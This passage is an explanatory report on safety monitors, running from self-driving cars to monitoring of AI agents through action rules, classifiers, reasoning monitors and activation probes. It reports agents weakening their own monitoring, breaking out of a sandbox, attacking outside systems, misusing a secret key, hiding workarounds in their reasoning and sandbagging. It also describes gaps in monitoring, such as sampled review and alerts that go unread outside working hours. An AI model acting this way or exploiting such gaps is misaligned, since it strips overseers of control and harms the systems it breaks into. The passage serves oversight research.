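Critics of system-level monitors question how a monitor can determine the state of the system. Designers often use a network because nothing simpler can take the same measurement. Guerin and colleagues write that there is currently no valid alternative to complex learned models for tasks such as detecting pedestrians. A monitor that triggers when a pedestrian is too close must first detect the pedestrian. If it uses the car's own network, it will miss any pedestrian the network misses, just as an alarm and a trip that share a gauge both fail when the gauge does.

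The objection applies especially to the study by Lin and colleagues, who assume that their monitor has the exact positions of the vehicle and all obstacles. When they removed five laser beams, the car's steering network lost some of its input, but the monitor's information stayed intact. They made the assumption openly, to separate prediction from perception, but a real car would have to do both. In a corridor 1.5 m wide, a car that must stay 0.3 m from each wall has 0.9 m in which to move. If the monitor's position estimate could be wrong by 0.2 m, the monitor would have to keep the car 0.5 m from each wall, leaving 0.5 m.

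In some systems, a separate instrument can measure the outcome. The taxiing network uses camera images to estimate the aircraft's distance from the centreline, but GPS and a runway map also give this distance and are unaffected by fog or glare. A robot arm's joint sensors can be used to calculate the position of its hand, so a monitor can detect when the hand has left the workspace without using camera images. Those sensors alone could not show whether the hand was about to strike a person.

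Several of these monitors are themselves learned, so they are harder to verify than a simple Simplex monitor. Like the networks they monitor, the forecaster for the taxiing aircraft and the trajectory predictors for the racing cars are neural networks whose faults engineers cannot list. Adaptive conformal prediction reduces the effect of the predictor's errors by measuring them, but it needs the true state afterwards to do so. A simple threshold on the GPS distance would be easier to verify but would give less warning.

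Where only a camera can detect the hazard, the monitor has to rely on signs that the camera's network may be wrong, such as low contrast or an unfamiliar scene. In the driving simulator, a monitor of this kind prevented half of the accidents but stopped the car far too often. It would work better if the car slowed down in an unfamiliar scene and braked hard only for an obstacle that radar had also detected. A false alarm would then delay the journey by a few seconds instead of ending it, and the slower car would need less distance to stop if the network had missed a person.

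## Language models that act as agents

A language model becomes an agent when a program lets it act as well as write. The model proposes an action, such as running a command, editing a file or sending a message. The program carries it out and returns the result, and the model chooses its next action. A coding agent can repeat this loop for hours without anyone watching.

Monitors for such agents can use two kinds of information that valves and engines do not provide. The first is the chain of thought, the reasoning that many recent models write in ordinary language before they act. The second is the model's activations, the numbers its network computes as it runs, which developers can record.

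### Four places for a trigger

| What the monitor checks | Example of a trigger | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Actions | The agent tries to contact a network address outside an approved list | Outcome-based |
| Output | A classifier rates the reply as dangerous laboratory advice | Outcome-based |
| Written reasoning | The agent writes that it will report tests it has not run | Cause-based |
| Activations | The internal pattern resembles one recorded during deception | Cause-based |

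An outcome-based monitor that blocks payments works whether the agent misread its instructions, followed instructions on a malicious web page or pursued an aim of its own. A cause-based monitor that detects intent to deceive misses harm caused by honest mistakes, such as an agent deleting the wrong database.

Developers often combine outcome-based and cause-based monitoring. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a safety report, grades the model's misbehaviour from 0 to 4. Level 3 covers acts that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting stored data without asking. Level 4 covers acts that are part of a broader misaligned plan. Two agents that delete the same data could therefore get different grades, because only level 4 depends on the reason for the act.

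### Rules on actions

The simplest action monitor is a list of what the agent may access. A sandbox, for example, confines the agent to certain files and network addresses. Some legitimate work requires access outside the sandbox, so OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has a procedure called Auto-review. When the agent requests to run certain commands outside the sandbox, a second model judges whether they are safe. It blocks any command it judges unsafe and tells the agent not to attempt anything similar.

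Blocking an action helps only if the agent then stops pursuing it. OpenAI tested this by starting agents at the moment after a refusal. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, kept pursuing the refused action in 5 per cent of runs at its highest reasoning setting, and Astra never did. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* (2026) reports that two agents doing ordinary engineering work later weakened the monitoring they were under, and that OpenAI then gave Auto-review specific instructions to block such changes.

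Developers can also give the rule to the agent itself. OpenAI's confirmation policy requires the agent to get the user's approval for listed steps, such as purchases and certain messages. In simulated offices with deliberately ambiguous tasks, the policy changed the share of runs with an unintended outcome as follows.

| Unintended outcome | Sol, no policy | Sol, with policy | Astra, no policy | Astra, with policy |
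|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any kind | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorised transaction | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Data leak | 14.1% | 8.8% | 4.3% | 4.5% |
| Unauthorised message | 12.9% | 8.4% | 1.7% | 1.4% |

For Sol, the policy cut unauthorised transactions by about four-fifths but data leaks by little more than a third. One likely reason is that an agent can easily recognise a purchase, but it can spot a leak only if it knows who is allowed to see the data.

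### Why the envelope is hard to state

A tank's safe pressure limit of 10 bar is the same whoever is on shift. The limit on an action such as deleting a folder depends on permission, because the deletion is harmless if the user wanted it and serious if not. People rarely write down in full what they permit. In one of OpenAI's simulations, a user asked Astra to find out why notifications were arriving twice. Astra took a secret key from a running service and used it to read messages, although nobody had said whether the debugging request allowed it to use the key.

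Monitors and graders can differ on which actions require consent. One OpenAI test checks whether a monitor can tell if an agent got consent before acting. When researchers reviewed the monitor's misses on Astra by hand, most were mismatches between the monitor and the grader, for example over which file operation needed confirmation or whether clicking a button marked "Compare" required consent.

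An agent can also go from a harmless state to an irreversible one in a single command, with less warning than in a physical process such as the tank, where the pressure passes through 8 and 9 bar before it reaches 10. No quantity shrinks steadily beforehand, so designers cannot calculate a recoverable set as they can for a drone. They can only list the actions that are hard to undo, such as payments, deletions and messages to outsiders, and add a check before each one.

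Unlike aircraft, agents can usually stop safely. Pausing is therefore a suitable response to almost any problem, whatever its cause, unless the agent is halfway through a task such as moving a database.

Stating the limit clearly also helps. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) put Astra in simulated hacking exercises where the internet seemed to be reachable by accident. The agent attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. These figures measure the agent's obedience, but a written limit also gives a monitor a specific rule to check the agent's actions against.

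### Output classifiers and false refusals

Designers can limit a model's output more easily when they can name the forbidden subjects. OpenAI scans conversations for biology, chemistry and cybersecurity in two tiers. A fast classifier first checks whether the conversation touches on one of these subjects. If it does, a slower model assigns the reply to a risk category and blocks it if the risk is high.

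The monitor uses two tiers to save computing. Suppose the slow check needs 20 per cent as much computing as the reply itself, while the fast check needs 1 per cent and sends 3 per cent of conversations to the slow one. Together they add 1 + 0.03 × 20, or 1.6 per cent, instead of 20. But the slow check never examines anything the fast one has let through.

SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, tested how Astra with its safeguards handled harmful and harmless requests. The system refused 82.9 per cent of the requests it should have refused, up from 66.2 per cent for Sol. It allowed 95.3 per cent of the harmless requests, down from 99 per cent. A biologist who sent 20 harmless requests like these each working day would go from about one refusal a week to about one a day. SecureBio counted refusals by the model and blocks by the classifiers together, so the figures do not show how much each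 contributed.

Whether a model should produce an output can also depend on whether the user is authorised to have it. Security staff sometimes need working code to show that a flaw is exploitable, and a criminal could use the same code. Astra completed 2.4 per cent of such requests under standard safeguards and 92 per cent under a programme for vetted defenders. A classifier given only the code cannot distinguish security staff from criminals, so OpenAI verifies the user instead.

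### Monitors that infer intent

A reasoning monitor is usually another language model. It reads the agent's chain of thought, often along with its actions, and checks for problems such as whether the agent is misleading its user. If the agent writes down a plan before acting, the monitor can trigger before any harm occurs. It can also distinguish sabotage from a mistake. OpenAI gives the example of sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly in a test or in safety research. The model's actions show only poor work, which could also be the best it can do.

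An activation probe does not depend on what the model writes. In its simplest form, it multiplies each activation *a* by a learned weight *w* and adds the results:

**score = *w*<sub>1</sub>*a*<sub>1</sub> + *w*<sub>2</sub>*a*<sub>2</sub> + … + *w*<sub>n</sub>*a*<sub>n</sub>**

The probe triggers when the score passes a threshold. Developers fit the weights to examples labelled harmful or harmless. The probe needs little extra computation because the network has already computed the activations, but a high score comes with no explanation that a reviewer could check. Activation patterns also differ between models, so OpenAI trains separate classifiers for each model.

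For higher-risk uses of Astra, OpenAI runs classifiers on the model's activations. If a classifier predicts harmful content, the system pauses the text being sent to the user while a separate check examines the content. The system blocks the reply only if that check confirms the harm. The uncertain early signal therefore causes a short delay, and the system decides whether to block the reply based on the outcome.

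### Actions alone compared with reasoning

To measure how much the reasoning adds, OpenAI uses tests that Guan and colleagues published in 2025. An agent performs a task, a second model answers a question about what the agent did, and researchers compare its answer with the known correct one. For Astra, the second model was GPT-5.6 Sol, which received only the reasoning, only the actions and final output, or everything.

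The tests fall into three types. Intervention tests change something in the task, for example by adding a hint, and check whether the change influenced the answer. Process tests use problems with few valid solutions and check which steps the agent took. Outcome-property tests check a measurable feature of the result, such as whether the agent cheated on a coding task.

Intervention tests are awkward to score, because an agent given a hint might have succeeded without it. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) uses this formula:

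**score = share of successes that the monitor attributes to the hint / smallest share that the hint must have caused**

The score cannot exceed 1. If an agent succeeds in 40 of 100 runs without the hint and 80 of 100 with it, the hint must have caused at least 40 of the 80 successes, a fraction of 0.5. If the monitor attributes 30 of the 80 to the hint, a fraction of 0.375, the score is 0.375/0.5, or 0.75. A monitor that flagged half the successes at random would score 1, so researchers also need a measure that counts false alarms.

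OpenAI's summary measure is the detection rate multiplied by the share of harmless cases the monitor leaves unflagged (the square of the two rates' geometric mean). A monitor that flags everything scores 0, and one that flags half of all cases at random scores 0.25.

On these tests, monitors that saw the agent's reasoning, with or without its actions, did substantially better than monitors that saw only the actions. They also did better when the agent wrote more. But Astra's reasoning was less revealing than Sol's at most lengths. Monitors that saw everything also did worse on Astra than on Sol, and only the monitors limited to actions did better on Astra.

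Most of the decline came from Astra writing less, and sometimes nothing. When researchers compared longer reasoning of equal length, the gap largely closed in several tests but remained in others. On some health questions, the planted change shifted Astra's answers, but its reasoning contained what looked like an independent justification. On coding tasks with no honest solution, Astra tended to describe its workaround as ordinary tidying, while Sol more openly described its own as a way around the constraint.

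The improvement for action monitors is partly real, because Astra's final answers acknowledged the planted information more often in two tests. In two other tests, the improvement came mainly from the monitor's mistakes about Sol. Some results also rest on little data, and OpenAI reports an outcome-property result with as few as three positive cases.

OpenAI's own view is that highly destructive actions are usually incriminating enough without the reasoning. The reasoning is most useful for subtler misconduct.

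### One real case in 560 alarms

Harmful sessions may be very rare, which would make false alarms a severe problem for any of these monitors. Suppose that one session in 100,000 is harmful, and that a monitor detects 90 per cent of harmful sessions and raises a false alarm on 0.5 per cent of the rest. In 100,000 sessions, it would raise on average 0.9 real alarms and about 500 false ones, so about one alarm in 560 would be real.

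A company with a million sessions a day would get about 5,000 alarms a day, nine of them real. If each alarm took ten minutes to check, checking them all would take about 100 people all day. For half the alarms to be real, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about 1 in 110,000 sessions.

OpenAI's summary measure hardly reflects this problem. The monitor above scores 0.90 × 0.995, or about 0.90. A monitor with ten times as many false alarms still scores 0.86, even though only about one in 5,600 of its alarms is real.

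Developers therefore check alarms in stages. In the table, each stage after the first keeps 90 per cent of the real alarms it receives and 2 per cent of the false ones.

| Stage (per million sessions) | Real alarms | False alarms | Share real |
|---|---|---|---|
| First monitor | 9 | 5,000 | 0.2% |
| Second check | 8.1 | 100 | 7.5% |
| Third check | 7.3 | 2 | 78% |

The staff now check about nine alarms a day, but the overall detection rate has fallen from 90 to 73 per cent. The calculation also assumes that the stages make independent mistakes. If all three are language models reading the same reasoning, they will probably misjudge many of the same sessions.

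False alarms also add up over long sessions, even when the rate per check is low. A monitor that checks an agent every half hour, with a 0.5 per cent chance of a false alarm at each check, would interrupt about 21 per cent of harmless day-long sessions.

The frequency of harm is uncertain. OpenAI took 54,218 past tasks from its employees' use of Codex, had Sol and Astra each produce the next stage of the work in a simulation, and graded the results with a monitor. The monitor flagged 73 of Sol's tasks (about 1 in 740) and 34 of Astra's (about 1 in 1,600) at level 3 or above. Overreach at these levels is much more common than the 1 in 100,000 assumed above. The monitor also flagged 13.6 per cent of Astra's tasks at level 1 or 2, so alerting a person to each would be impractical.

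Neither model received a flag at level 4. According to OpenAI, this level has fired only as a false positive or in staged tests, so every alarm from real use has been false. IT Brief Australia, reporting on an earlier stage of the company's monitoring, likewise says that tens of millions of monitored runs produced no incident of the highest severity in real conversations. With no real cases on record, nobody can calculate what share of future alarms at this level will be real.

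Some of the fall from 73 flags to 34 could be missed detections, because OpenAI judged misbehaviour by reading the reasoning, and Astra's reasoning reveals less. The office tests suggest that much of the improvement is genuine, because Astra also caused far fewer unintended outcomes there. Astra's reasoning referred to the possibility of a test in 9.6 per cent of the simulated tasks, compared with 2.8 per cent for Sol, but excluding those tasks did not shrink the difference in results.

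### Developers' monitoring in 2026

Monitoring changed quickly in 2026 as agents began to work for longer. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes an internal model that could work alone for very long periods and kept trying where earlier models had given up. Once, it was instructed to post its results only in the company's chat system, but it spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox and then posted them on a public website. In another case, each step looked acceptable, but the steps together produced a result that nobody would have approved.

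OpenAI paused access to the model and built a monitor that reviews the whole session instead of one action at a time. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who can let the work continue if the alarm was false. When OpenAI replayed a small set of earlier cases, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions, and the ones they missed were low-severity. The test favours the safeguards, because OpenAI built them in response to such incidents.

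By August, OpenAI had many of Astra's training and evaluation jobs on hold until they met stricter security requirements. In September, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the company extended misalignment monitoring to all outside use of Astra that involves tools, "with significant compute cost". This monitor runs alongside the agent without holding each action for approval, so a harmful action can finish before the monitor intervenes. Some requests also arrive without any link to earlier ones, so the system cannot join them into one session.

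OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026), published in late October, sets out the company's internal system in four layers, followed by a human response. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents From Taking Unauthorised Actions* explains how the first three work:

1. Activation probes screen the traffic. OpenAI sets them to miss as little as possible, at the price of more false alarms.
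2. A reviewing model examines the recent conversation, reasoning and tool use.
3. If the reviewer finds something suspicious, an investigating agent reconstructs events and can run code to examine the evidence.

OpenAI also sends the reviewer a random 5 per cent of the activity that the probes have passed, to estimate how much harmful activity they miss. If the sample contained two harmful cases, the best estimate for all the passed activity would be about 40. Because the probes are so sensitive, activity from certain training runs of the most advanced models and from internal Codex use goes straight to the reviewer.

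How much warning such a system gives depends on which event counts as the start of the harm. In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that OpenAI later replayed the recorded activity through its expanded system, which would have alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the escape and more than 30 hours before the break-in. In a live case in September, the system flagged within 15 minutes an agent that had reached the internet, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. The September case is better evidence because OpenAI expanded the system after the Hugging Face attack, so the replay tested it on an incident OpenAI already knew about.

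An early alert is useful only if someone responds to it. Diario TI's *Cómo vigilan OpenAI, Anthropic y Google DeepMind a sus propios agentes de IA* (2026) reports that OpenAI's alerts reach human responders only during working hours, except in its most advanced training runs, and that alerts for internal Codex traffic are switched off. METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risk, tested an earlier version of the system in July and August. They found that about 10 per cent of the Codex traffic due for monitoring may have gone unreviewed between May and July. OpenAI says it has fixed most of the faults they found.

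Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reviews records of internal use afterwards, using monitors that are weaker than the models they check. For some traffic, it reviews only a 0.2 per cent sample, and its own incidents during cybersecurity tests occurred in traffic of this kind. At that rate, about 350 separate incidents would have to occur for the company to have an even chance of sampling one. METR concluded in October that the risk from Anthropic's models was low mainly because of their limited abilities, not because of the safeguards.

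### Actions or intent

Supporters of monitoring actions point out that models' written reasoning is becoming less informative. AISI measured the hardest mathematics problems that models can solve half the time without writing any reasoning, with difficulty expressed as a length of time. The result was 3.6 minutes for Sol and 30.9 minutes for Astra, though Astra may have seen some of the problems in training. Astra also followed instructions about the form of its reasoning in 93 per cent of cases, compared with 48 per cent for Sol. If a model can shape its reasoning on request, what it writes is weaker evidence of how it reached its answer.

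In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Pachocki and colleagues (2026) link both trends to how OpenAI builds models. Models that predict text better, and models with certain design changes, can do more without written reasoning. Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results, can increase the model's control over what it writes. Pachocki and colleagues expect models to become harder to monitor through their reasoning as their capabilities grow, but call both measures imperfect.

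One of those design changes has drawn particular concern. Fortune (2026) reports that Astra does part of its reasoning in a form other than natural language, and that OpenAI researchers replied that they had limited this. OpenAI is also confident that design changes do not explain Astra's greater control over its reasoning.

A model can leave out what influenced it even when a task is too hard to solve without writing out its reasoning. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) reports such cases, contrary to the hope that needing to write would force a model to reveal its influences.

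Other results are less discouraging. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) compared 12 models and found that how control over reasoning relates to ease of monitoring depends on the kind of control and the kind of test. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) found that DiffusionGemma was about as easy to monitor as Gemma, its conventional counterpart, even though it has a different design and wrote less. AISI could generally understand Astra's reasoning despite its compressed style.

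Supporters of inferring intent argue that harm can build up from permitted steps. Suppose an agent may spend up to £100 at a time without asking, and it buys 40 services at £90 each. The total is £3,600, but no single purchase triggers the limit. Someone reading the agent's reasoning might have seen the plan after the second purchase.

Supporters of action triggers can answer that this limit was on the wrong quantity. A cap of £500 a day would have stopped the agent at the sixth purchase, whatever its reasons. Such caps work for money, messages and deleted files, which a program can total, but not for harms that nobody thought to total, or for sandbagging, where no single action or sum of actions is forbidden. OpenAI's monitor for long sessions assesses what outcome a sequence of actions is leading towards, but for open-ended work the best evidence of that outcome is often the agent's stated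 plan.

Unlike pressure gauges, reasoning monitors can also become less reliable because of training. If developers penalise a model whenever its reasoning triggers the monitor, the model may learn to write more innocent-looking reasoning without behaving any better. OpenAI says it is fairly confident that it put no significant direct pressure of this kind on Astra. It also says it will not let monitoring decline further beyond a certain limit without new ways to show that its models are aligned, and it is studying activation monitoring as an alternative.

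A designer can combine the two kinds of monitor, so that suspicious reasoning pauses a session and fixed limits block payments or deletions. If the reasoning then becomes unreadable, the designer loses early warning, but the spending cap still works. The loss would be greater for sandbagging, where a model deliberately underperforms, because there is no equivalent limit to guard against it.
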